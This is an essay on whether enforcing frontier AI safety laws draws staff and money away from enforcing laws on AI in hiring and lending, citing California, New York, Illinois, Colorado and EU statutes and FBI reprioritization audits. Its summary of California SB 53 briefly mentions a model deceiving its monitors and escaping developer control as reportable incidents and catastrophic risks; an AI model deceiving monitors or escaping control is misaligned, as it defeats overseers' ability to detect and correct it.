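# Do frontier safety laws and application-level AI laws compete for enforcement capacity?

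## The two kinds of AI law and who enforces them

Frontier safety laws aim to reduce catastrophic risk by placing duties on the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Application-level AI laws govern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, lending, insurance or health care, and mostly bind the organisations that use the software. California, Illinois and the European Union have both kinds, as does New York if one counts New York City's law on hiring software. Public authorities have limited staff and money to enforce these laws, so enforcing one kind could leave less for the other.

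When a legislature gives a new AI law to an attorney general's office whose consumer protection lawyers are all busy, the office can hire more if the legislature pays for them. Otherwise it has to move lawyers off other cases or leave the new law mostly unenforced. Colorado came close to this position in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that scores, ranks or recommends in decisions about people, and only the attorney general can enforce it. In *SB 26-189*, the legislature's official estimate of the bill's cost (a fiscal note), Armstrong and Vivek (2026) allowed for 0.4 of one lawyer's working year to write the rules, and for nobody after that. They expected the office to handle any investigations alongside its other consumer complaints.

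Colorado has no frontier safety law to enforce as well. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists only California, New York and Illinois as states with such a law.

### An incident report and a rejected applicant

California's frontier law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One example is a model that, in everyday use inside the company, deceives the systems that monitor it in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The text of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists three other kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from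 a catastrophic risk that has come about.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool falls well outside this definition, however many people it harms.

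Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a job, the employer's screening software gives her a low score, and the employer turns her down. Once Colorado's act applies, the employer must already have told her that it uses such software, and within 30 days of the rejection it must describe in plain language what part the software played. She can ask to correct wrong personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a trained person with authority to change the decision review it. If the employer does none of this, she can complain to the attorney general.

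The software in the second case may well run on a model from the developer in the first. But the state must do quite different work to enforce the two laws, at nearly every step.

### How an authority enforces a law

Enforcement begins with rulemaking, well before any lawsuit. Statutes leave terms open, and the authority settles them by publishing a draft, taking comments, usually holding a hearing, and adopting a final text. This can be slow. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department went through two drafts and two hearings before adopting final rules on 6 April 2023, and it set the start of enforcement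 for 5 July, almost twenty months after the city council's vote (Perkins Coie, *New York City Adopts Final Rules*, 2023).

An agency's rules also determine how much enforcement work comes later. New York City's law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement. The agency took this to mean that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score and the interview equal weight is therefore outside the law. Colorado's test is broader because it includes software whose output is a more than trivial factor affecting the outcome. The attorney general may refine that test and must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin.

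The authority then has to hear about possible violations. Frontier developers must report their own critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. All three states also require them to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally every three months. Colorado's attorney general will get no such reports from employers and lenders, and will depend largely on complaints. This is one reason the notices matter, since an applicant who does not know that software scored her has little basis for a complaint.

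The third step is investigation. In New York, a new office must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public. Colorado's act has no similar duty to look into each complaint, but it requires businesses to keep compliance records for three years so that investigators can request them. Illinois has moved part of the work to private auditors. From 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and send the state a redacted copy of the audit report, which state staff still have to read.

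Some laws then give the business a cure period, which is time to fix the violation before being sued. In Colorado, the attorney general must first send a notice of violation if he thinks a cure is possible, and can sue only if the business hasn't fixed the problem within 60 days. He may skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires on 1 January 2030. The three frontier laws have no comparable provision, so the attorney general can go straight to court. Staff have to write the notice and check the fix, but a cure period may save more staff time than it takes if most businesses comply at that point.

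The last step is a lawsuit or a fine. New York's office can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement, but only the attorney general can sue for the million-dollar penalties. New York City's fines are far smaller and accumulate by the day. An employer who used an unaudited tool for 30 days would face at most $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29, or $44,000, not counting any fines for missing notices.

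Colorado's act and the New York and Illinois frontier laws create no new right for private citizens to sue. In California, only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalties, although employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue. Where private suits are not available and the public office responsible for enforcement lacks the lawyers to bring a case, no one else can bring it.

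### What enforcement capacity consists of

Enforcement capacity means the staff, money, expertise, legal powers and leadership time that an authority has for applying a law. These five run short in different ways, so they are best considered separately.

Staff is the easiest resource to count. Governments measure it in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full-time for a year. Money pays for staff, outside experts, computer systems and long cases against companies with good lawyers. It may come from general taxation or from the regulated firms. New York and Illinois, for instance, charge large developers a share of the cost of running their frontier laws.

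Expertise is less interchangeable than either. To check a bias audit in New York City, an official needs to understand what the city calls an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives a ratio of about 0.84. An official with some statistics and a knowledge of discrimination law can interpret that figure. Judging whether a developer has followed its own plan for keeping model weights secure, or whether a model really deceived its monitors, requires different training. Some skills would serve both kinds of law, such as reading technical documentation and questioning engineers. Two teams might want to hire people with those skills at the same time.

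Unlike the other items on the list, legal powers are not used up when an authority exercises them. An attorney general who demands documents from one company can still demand them from the next. The wording of the statute limits what an authority can do. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules under SB 53 only to accept compliance with equivalent federal standards on incident reporting. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the corresponding office in New York a general power to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements.

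Leadership time is the hardest of the five to measure. A senior official has to decide which cases to bring, approve the rules, answer the legislature's questions and take the political consequences. An office has only one attorney general, however many lawyers it hires.

### The laws side by side

The table lists the laws that the argument depends on. "Start date" means the date the duties begin to bind, which in several cases is later than the date the law came into force.

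| Kind | Law | Main duty | Start date | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| Frontier | New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
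| Frontier | Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Frontier | EU rules on general-purpose AI models | Document the model; for models with systemic risk, also assess and reduce the risks | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
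| Application | Colorado SB 26-189 | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, offer human review | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
| Application | Illinois HB 3773 | Avoid discriminatory use of AI in employment; notify workers and applicants | 1 January 2026 | Department of Human Rights | Remedies under the state's Human Rights Act |
| Application | New York City Local Law 144 | Obtain a yearly bias audit; notify candidates | 1 January 2023; enforcement from 5 July 2023 | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | $500, then $1,500 per later violation |
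| Application | California employment regulations | Avoid discriminatory automated decisions; keep records | 1 October 2025 | Civil Rights Department | Remedies under the state's employment discrimination law |
| Application | California privacy regulations | Give notice of ADMT and, in many cases, a way to opt out | 1 January 2027 for the ADMT duties | Privacy Protection Agency; attorney general | $2,500 per violation, $7,500 if intentional, before inflation adjustments |
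| Application | California SB 1120, on health insurance | Leave decisions on medical necessity to a licensed professional | 1 January 2025 | Department of Managed Health Care; Department of Insurance | Penalties under existing health plan and insurance law |
| Application | EU rules on high-risk AI systems | Manage risks, keep documentation, ensure human oversight | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Mainly national market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most duties |

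The three state frontier laws all apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and all reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face the million-dollar penalties.

New York's amended act sets its threshold for deaths or injuries at 50 people, as California and Illinois do, and its computing test counts only operations, not cost. Older descriptions of the act are still in circulation. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries and a test of $100 million in computing costs.

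The AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's AI law in federal court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that the case could delay the new act's start. A court order of 27 April 2026, which Armstrong and Vivek describe, bars the attorney general from starting enforcement until he has finished his rules and the court has ruled in that case. So the act's duties may well bind businesses in January 2027 before the attorney general can act on a breach.

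The European Union puts both kinds of rule in one regulation, the AI Act. Its general-purpose rules cover models trained with less computation than the American frontier laws require. They apply to any model that can perform many different tasks, and the extra duties for "systemic risk" are presumed to apply from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules cover systems in listed sensitive areas and safety components of regulated products. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, they apply from December 2027 to uses such as employment screening and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to products such as medical devices. Both dates are postponements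 made by an amending regulation, which has been in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley (2026). The same amendment widened the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so the division between the Commission's work and that of national regulators is less clear than the table suggests.

State attorneys general can sue under all three state frontier laws, and they also enforce Colorado's act and California's privacy regulations. The civil rights, health and insurance regulators in the table have only application-level duties. Any competition for lawyers is therefore more likely in attorneys general's offices than at these regulators.

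### A handful of developers, many thousands of deployers

The laws also differ greatly in how many parties they regulate. The frontier laws cover only large-scale developers. Few organisations can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and fewer still also have more than $500 million in revenue. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers California intended to regulate, and the full list is longer but still short.

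Application-level laws apply to organisations according to how they use AI. Colorado's act covers anyone doing business in the state who lets automated decision-making technology (ADMT) materially influence decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, and calls them deployers. A bank that uses ADMT to score loan applications is a deployer, as is a landlord who uses it to rank tenants or a warehouse that uses it to filter CVs. Insurers who already follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most health-care decisions by organisations under the federal health privacy law fall outside the act's main duties. Many thousands of employers, lenders and landlords could still come within the act if they use such tools.

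Frontier developers can often stay outside Colorado's act, because a general chatbot does not count as ADMT if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A business that buys such a model and builds a hiring tool on it takes on the duties instead. The two groups still overlap, because an AI company is also an employer. If it screened Colorado applicants with software, it would owe them the same notices as any other firm.

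The number of companies a law covers affects how an office enforces it and what difference gaining or losing one lawyer makes. With a handful of developers, an office can read every framework and quarterly summary and get to know the people who write them, but each file is difficult because of its depth. An office can't read everything from thousands of deployers, so it has to sample, wait for complaints, or pick a few cases in the hope that other businesses take notice.

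Authorities can also identify large developers more easily than deployers. Large developers must file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and both states will publish the names of those that do. Colorado's act has no register of deployers, so the state's attorney general will have to find out who they are, most often from the people they have turned down.

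## The case that the laws compete

The argument that the laws compete starts from the shortage of lawyers in an attorney general's office. A frontier safety law crowds out enforcement of application-level laws because it gives the office duties it can't refuse, and the lawyers who take them on have less time for laws on hiring tools and loan software.

### Who holds the premises

The best-known complaint of this kind is about public debate on existential risk, the risk that AI could end humanity. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call it the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Among the critics they cite, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants attention on known problems such as biased training data and the loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards warnings of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily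 in AI companies. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives a dominant voice in policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about AI that does not yet exist. Its conclusion is that present harms get less attention than they should.

None of that concerns the staff of an enforcement agency. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which maps the dispute between researchers in AI ethics and those in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), comes a little closer. It reports a complaint from the ethics side that work on existential risk draws away money and distracts regulators, as well as funders and academics. Some on the alignment side deny that any such imbalance exists.

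Swoboda and colleagues reject the Distraction Argument, arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. The veto is weaker evidence now, since California enacted SB 53 a year later. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Even if their reply succeeds, it addresses debate and legislation rather than enforcement. A legislature can pass two bills in one session fairly easily, but the time a lawyer spends on one case is not available for another.

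*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) comes closest to making the point about staff. It observes that EU institutions and member states are building AI oversight at the same time, which will "further intensify competition for scarce resources". A specialist who leaves a national authority for the AI Office may well move from enforcing one kind of law to enforcing the other. The paper mentions this competition only in passing and gives no figures for the specialists any national authority has lost.

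The argument that the laws compete assumes that enforcement staff does not grow when a new law passes. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) shows that a legislature's analysts can plan for a new AI law on that basis, since it left investigations to the attorney general's existing staff. Colorado has no frontier law, so the note is not evidence that one law displaces another.

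The full claim about enforcement capacity has to be combined from these arguments. The critics of existential-risk talk care about which harms get neglected, and the legal scholars and fiscal analysts describe the staffing limits that could cause the neglect.

### From a new duty to a dropped case

Suppose an office cannot hire this year and a new statute adds to its work. The statute sets deadlines for some of the new tasks or says the office "shall" do them, so the office must do them whatever else is waiting. It does other tasks, including most investigations, only if it has time. As the mandatory tasks grow, the time left for investigations shrinks, even if the office still thinks hiring discrimination matters just as much.

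Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the new office "shall" review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. In a busy month, the office could lawfully set aside all the public's reports but would still have to review every developer's. From 2028, it must also produce an annual report.

The 72-hour deadline in this example binds developers, and the act sets no date by which the office must finish a review, so a quick reading might be enough. Both kinds of report also concern frontier models, so the example shows that compulsory work takes priority over optional work, but not that frontier work takes priority over hiring cases. That could happen only if the same office handled both. The attorney general's office might, because the act requires the new office to consider forwarding incident reports and risk summaries there, but how far the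 same lawyers handle both depends on staffing.

Deadlines have a stronger effect than the word "shall" alone. Gersen and O'Connell observe in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that where resources are limited, "deadlines reshuffle agency resources". This is partly because of how courts treat them. According to a law-school text on Open Casebook, federal judges usually defer to an agency's enforcement priorities, and suits over unreasonable delay are very hard to win unless a statute sets a specific deadline for a particular action. An agency may therefore have to defend a missed deadline in court, but probably not a complaint left in its queue. State courts have their own rules, so this reasoning applies to New York or Illinois only by analogy.

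Colorado's budget follows the same order, funding the rulemaking, which has a deadline, but not the handling of complaints. From January 2028 the attorney general must also report to the legislature each year on enforcement, and Armstrong and Vivek expected existing staff to absorb that work too. Application-level laws therefore also create compulsory paperwork for their enforcers, which can displace casework under the same laws. Anyone who blames a frontier law for a fall in investigations would have to rule out this explanation.

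### Two theories of divided effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a worker with several tasks may neglect some of them. In one of their examples, opponents of a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test does not measure.

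In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, t₁, t₂ and so on, at a personal cost C. The employer cannot see the effort. For each task it sees a signal, which is a result that depends on effort, μ, plus random error, and it pays a wage that rises with the signals at rates α₁, α₂ and so on. For most of the analysis Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the cost depends only on total effort, so that an hour on one task is as burdensome as an hour on any other. With two tasks and a separate signal for each, a worker who does some of both will choose the amounts at which

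α₁μ₁′(t₁) = α₂μ₂′(t₂) = C′(t₁ + t₂)

The first two terms are what a little more effort on each task adds to the wage, and the third is what that effort costs the worker. If the employer raises α₁, the worker does more of task 1. Total effort rises and each further hour becomes more costly, so the worker cuts back on task 2 until the return on it matches the higher cost. Effort therefore shifts toward better-rewarded tasks. It also tends to shift toward tasks that are easier to measure, because a large reward for a badly measured task makes the worker's pay uncertain, and the employer has to compensate a cautious worker for that risk.

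When this model is applied to AI law, the legislature is the employer and the enforcement office is the worker. The rewards are bigger budgets, easier hearings and promotion. Legislators can easily count the incident reports an office reviews and the annual reports it publishes. They have a much harder time telling whether an investigation of a hiring tool was thorough, or how many applicants were treated fairly because employers feared an investigation. Under the model, new countable frontier duties will therefore pull effort away from such investigations.

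But the same reasoning can favour application-level laws. An office can easily count closed complaints and settlements, but not catastrophes that didn't happen. If it wants good numbers, it might rush its review of a developer's safety framework and pursue simple cases against employers who failed to send notices. The model therefore predicts too much countable work and too little slow work under both kinds of law. It also applies less strongly to public officials than to workers with bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract when important tasks are hard to measure, and most government lawyers already earn a fixed wage.

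The legal scholar Biber (2009) applies the theory to public agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. He calls two goals complements if work on one makes the other easier to achieve, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. He argues that agencies will do too little on goals that are hard to measure and that compete with more measurable ones. This can happen even in an agency that wants exactly what the legislature wants. One of his examples is the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which for years concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings because they were easier to investigate and prosecute. It neglected drug distribution and other organised crime, which carried more risk of scandal and corruption.

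On this account, complicated discrimination cases will suffer in a shared office if frontier duties are easier to measure and take up the same hours. But Biber also writes that an agency may be slow to take up a goal the legislature adds later if it has an established mission and staff who trained for that mission and chose the job because of it. In a consumer protection bureau, the frontier law is the later addition, so this tendency would protect the discrimination cases. New York's new office will have frontier safety as its whole mission, but it will not handle hiring cases.

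Biber recognises that legislatures can't reward agencies as precisely as firms reward workers, and that hearings and budget cuts take up legislators' time. His theory is also harder to apply here because in his main case, the US Forest Service, logging and wilderness compete for the same land, while an incident report and a hiring complaint compete only for staff time. If staff learn something from one that helps with the other, the two are complements and the theory's prediction reverses.

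Later research on agencies with several missions partly supports the theory. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that US federal agencies with more programmes perform worse, which supports the case that the laws compete. However, it attributes this largely to programmes that force an agency into conflicting stances towards the same targets. Frontier developers and deployers are mostly different organisations, so this problem should be small here. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) also uses a formal model to show that one agency with competing missions can do better than two separate agencies when the underlying tasks need coordination.

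Holmstrom and Milgrom would give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A legislature that sets up a separate frontier team does something similar, since the team's paperwork can't then take up the investigators' time unless someone reassigns them.

### An office of 20

A small example shows how much depends on funding. The numbers are purely illustrative. An office of 20 people enforces consumer protection law, including a law on hiring software. The legislature gives it a frontier law that needs the full-time work of 8 people, and pays for no new posts, 4 or 8. The loss to the office's other work is then

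staff lost to other work = staff needed − staff funded

and dividing that loss by the staff needed gives the unfunded share, the part of the new law's enforcement work for which the legislature provides no new money or staff.

| New posts funded | Staff lost to other work | Staff left for other work | Fall in other work | Unfunded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | 40% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 50% |
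| 8 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for other work are averages, and some kinds of work can shrink by much more. Suppose 12 of the original 20 staff already do compulsory work and the other 8 choose which complaints to investigate. If the legislature funds no posts and the office protects its compulsory work, all 8 investigators move to the frontier law. Work outside the frontier law falls by 40%, but discretionary investigations stop altogether. If the legislature funds 4 posts, discretionary investigations fall by half.

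The formula assumes that the office enforces the new law in full. If the office has no new posts and assigns only 3 people to the frontier law instead of 8, most of the frontier work doesn't get done, and the office's other work still loses 3 people. The laws still compete in that case, but the frontier law has the larger shortfall.

It also assumes that an office can hire the staff it has money for. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical roles at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 for senior technical experts in leading AI companies' European offices. If an office has money for 8 specialists but can hire only 5, it must leave some of the work undone or reassign 3 existing staff, who may not have the right training. So a law whose unfunded share is zero on paper could still take staff from other work for a year or two.

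### Why officials might put catastrophe first

The argument from stakes is a reason to expect an understaffed office to neglect the application-level law, though arithmetic cannot settle the question. Officials may rank a small chance of mass casualties above a large number of individual harms. An official might believe, to use an illustrative figure, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would kill 20,000 people. That amounts to 20 expected deaths a year, and the official may decide that a few hundred unfair rejections by hiring software can wait. Officials who fear blame also have reason to put the frontier safety law first, because a legislature would certainly investigate an office that had ignored a warning before a disaster, but might never notice 300 unread complaints about CV filters.

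FBI officials acted on such a ranking after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, compares fiscal years 2000 and 2004. The FBI formally moved 1,143 field agent positions out of traditional crime, mostly into terrorism work. The number of agents actually working on traditional crime fell by almost twice as many, from 6,664 to 4,474. FBI officials attributed the difference mainly to an instruction that field offices leave no terrorism matter unaddressed.

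Civil rights enforcement is the most telling part of the audit. The FBI allotted 153 agents to it in both years, but the number working on it fell from 162 to 122, and new cases fell by about 41%, from 2,675 to 1,566. In financial crime, the FBI cut the agents working on bank fraud of less than $100,000 from 111 to 20, while putting more agents on corporate fraud, its top financial priority. A single complaint about a hiring tool is more like a small bank fraud case than a corporate fraud case.

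*The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement* (Nguyen, 2021) tests whether white-collar crime rises when the FBI pursues fewer cases, which might not happen if other agencies step in or the dropped cases are unimportant. It compares areas where FBI offices shifted heavily to counterterrorism with areas where they shifted less. The offices that shifted more referred fewer white-collar cases to prosecutors, and wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions rose more in their areas.

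Other evidence on the FBI is less clear. *FBI Transformation* (2004), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, called the data inconclusive on how the FBI's shift to counterterrorism affected traditional crime enforcement. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General surveyed state and local police agencies, and only 5 to 9% reported harm to their own work in each of four broad areas of crime. In interviews, however, officials described gaps, above all in financial crime.

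The comparison with AI law is even looser. The FBI's director moved agents after an attack that had killed almost 3,000 people. An attorney general who receives a developer's risk summary is under nothing like that pressure. There is also far less frontier work for his staff to do, because there are only a handful of large developers to watch. Once someone has read every file properly, another lawyer may do little to prevent a catastrophe but a good deal to help rejected job applicants. An official who considers what one more lawyer would achieve, rather than which danger is worse overall, might well assign that lawyer to the hiring cases.

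### What would show the view to be wrong

Enforcing one kind of law can crowd out enforcing the other only if both draw on the same resources. The argument fails where separate teams enforce the two kinds of law and neither borrow staff from each other nor recruit from the same small group of specialists. It would also fail in a shared office if the legislature funded the frontier work, the office filled the posts, and application-level enforcement carried on as before.

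A harder test is an office that takes on frontier duties without funding for a large share of them. If the laws compete, that office will spend fewer hours on application-level cases and open fewer investigations per hundred complaints. If those figures hold steady while the office does its frontier work properly, the office had slack or became more efficient, and the 20-person example is too pessimistic. The test should count hours and cases rather than posts, because the FBI's civil rights posts stayed level while the amount of civil rights work fell.

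A fall in investigations would not prove that the laws compete, since budget cuts, better compliance by employers or a change of attorney general could also cause it. A better test, based on Nguyen's method, would compare states that have a frontier law with similar states that don't, before and after the law takes effect. If investigations fall equally in both groups, the frontier law is probably not the cause. The frontier law also can't explain why an agency brings few application-level cases if it was already bringing few before the law took effect.

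The argument from stakes could fail even if the two kinds of law do compete for staff. An office might let developers' reports pile up while it pursues employers and lenders, perhaps because rejected applicants vote and complain. Critics who worry about present harms would then be wrong about which kind of law was neglected.

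## The case that they do not compete, or help each other

A frontier safety law might take no capacity away from application-level enforcement, for any of three reasons. The two kinds of law may draw on separate pools of staff and money. Work on one may help with the other. Or laws on hiring and lending may go unenforced for reasons unrelated to frontier AI. The first two reasons are in tension, because staff who work on both kinds of law can't belong to separate pools.

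### Few firms, other agencies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier rules should cover large AI developers as companies, identified for example by their yearly research spending, rather than particular models or uses. They count five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems, and leave out narrow software such as tools that process insurance claims. The paper is about whom a law should cover, not how an attorney general should staff it, but it supplies the main premise of the separate-pools argument, that a frontier regulator has a short list of companies to supervise and little reason to deal with employers or landlords.

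Few models appear to be large enough for the American frontier laws to cover. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by a Washington think tank, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where the EU's systemic-risk duties apply but the American laws do not. The count of three is probably too low, since it includes none of the models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2026. Even if the true number were several times higher, there would still be far fewer developers than employers who screen applicants with software.

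New York's act gives an idea of the workload. If ten large developers operate in the state and each sends a risk summary every three months, the new office will receive 40 a year. Each developer must also renew its disclosure statement every two years, which adds about five documents a year, and review its safety framework every year, which could add ten revised versions. Not counting incident reports and the reports that developers publish with new models, that makes roughly one document a week, which a small team could read.

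That team would also be separate from the people who handle hiring complaints. None of the agencies that receive developers' reports in California, New York and Illinois enforces a hiring law. Large developers in New York and Illinois also help pay for the work.

The short list of frontier developers may grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to fixed computing thresholds partly because more companies will cross them as computing gets cheaper, which could divert regulators from the most serious risks when governments already lack technical expertise. Regulators may also have to settle how to count computing, such as whether a developer must include what it used to generate training data or what it spent on a run that failed and had to be restarted. The New York State Senate's text counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention either case. A company just under the threshold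 has an incentive to count in its own favour, and checking its figures would take specialists. The $500 million revenue test limits this problem for the heaviest duties, but not for the incident reports that smaller frontier developers must file.

A more serious difficulty is that a state can fund a second team, but it has only one governor and one attorney general. New York's office must send its yearly report to the governor, the party leaders in both chambers and senior members of two technology committees. These officials also help decide what happens to laws on hiring and lending. Only the attorney general can sue for the million-dollar penalties, so a case against a large developer would need decisions from the leaders of an office with many other cases.

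A defender of separate pools can argue convincingly that, in a quiet year, the small number of frontier developers means few such decisions, and a routine complaint against a landlord seldom needs the attorney general's personal attention. After a serious incident, however, one developer could occupy the attorney general and the best trial lawyers for months, regardless of who funded the office that received the report.

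### Joining near-term and long-term policy

Researchers were arguing for joint work on near-term and long-term AI risks well before any state had a frontier law. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) described a split between "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they reconcile around their common interest in AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that policies and collaborations on today's problems could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on today's problems could use forecasting by people focused on the long term.

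Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused some of the conflict. People who say "long-term" may mean that the AI is much more advanced, that its effects lie far ahead, that the effects are uncertain, or that they are extreme. An issue can have one of these features without the others. Both New York's frontier act and New York City's hiring law, for example, apply to systems that already exist, and they differ mainly in how extreme and how certain the harms are. Prunkl and Whittlestone also point out that bias in current software could have very long-lasting effects on inequality. So an official who enforces a hiring law isn't necessarily neglecting the future, though he still has to decide which cases to handle first.

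The most developed proposal is Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave their deeper dispute unresolved. One of their examples is rules against AI-enabled disinformation, since both sides of the dispute want the public to be able to make informed decisions. They warn that if researchers treat policymakers' attention as zero-sum, policymakers may start to see them as rival interest groups and listen to neither. Sætra and Danaher have a similar worry in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), and want the assessment of a particular risk kept separate from the politics of risk.

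Stix and Maas support their warning with two historical cases. Technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, by Stix and Maas's account, missed a chance to engage politicians in the responsible development of their field. Both cases are about getting rules adopted, so they are weak evidence on enforcement, where the question is whether an investigator has time for a complaint once a law has passed.

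Stix and Maas also acknowledge that an agreement that skips the underlying dispute can collapse when circumstances change, and that it can end a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy. It can also settle on a principle too vague to act on. They therefore recommend agreeing only on specific measures.

The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* lists three such measures: legal liability for harm, more scrutiny of how companies build models, and human oversight of automated systems. The Center exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, yet it took two of these from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute and the third from the EU's draft AI Act. It argues that a person who can override a system may catch a biased decision and may also be able to shut down a dangerous system. Colorado's right to human review is a modest version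 of human oversight.

Others are wary of a joint agenda. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions on superintelligence weaken AI governance. They would focus on accountability instead. Many requirements of application-level laws would fit that approach, as would a developer's duty to report incidents, but a regulator that started from speculation about superintelligence would not.

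### What two enforcement teams could share

Documents are the easiest thing for enforcers to share. New York's frontier act will require developers to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. An investigator in Denver might suspect that a company marketed a general chatbot for screening job applicants, which could bring the chatbot under Colorado's act. The investigator could start with the report the developer published under New York's act, at no cost to Colorado. But the report would not have to show how often the model rejects women or older applicants, so the investigator would still need the employer's data.

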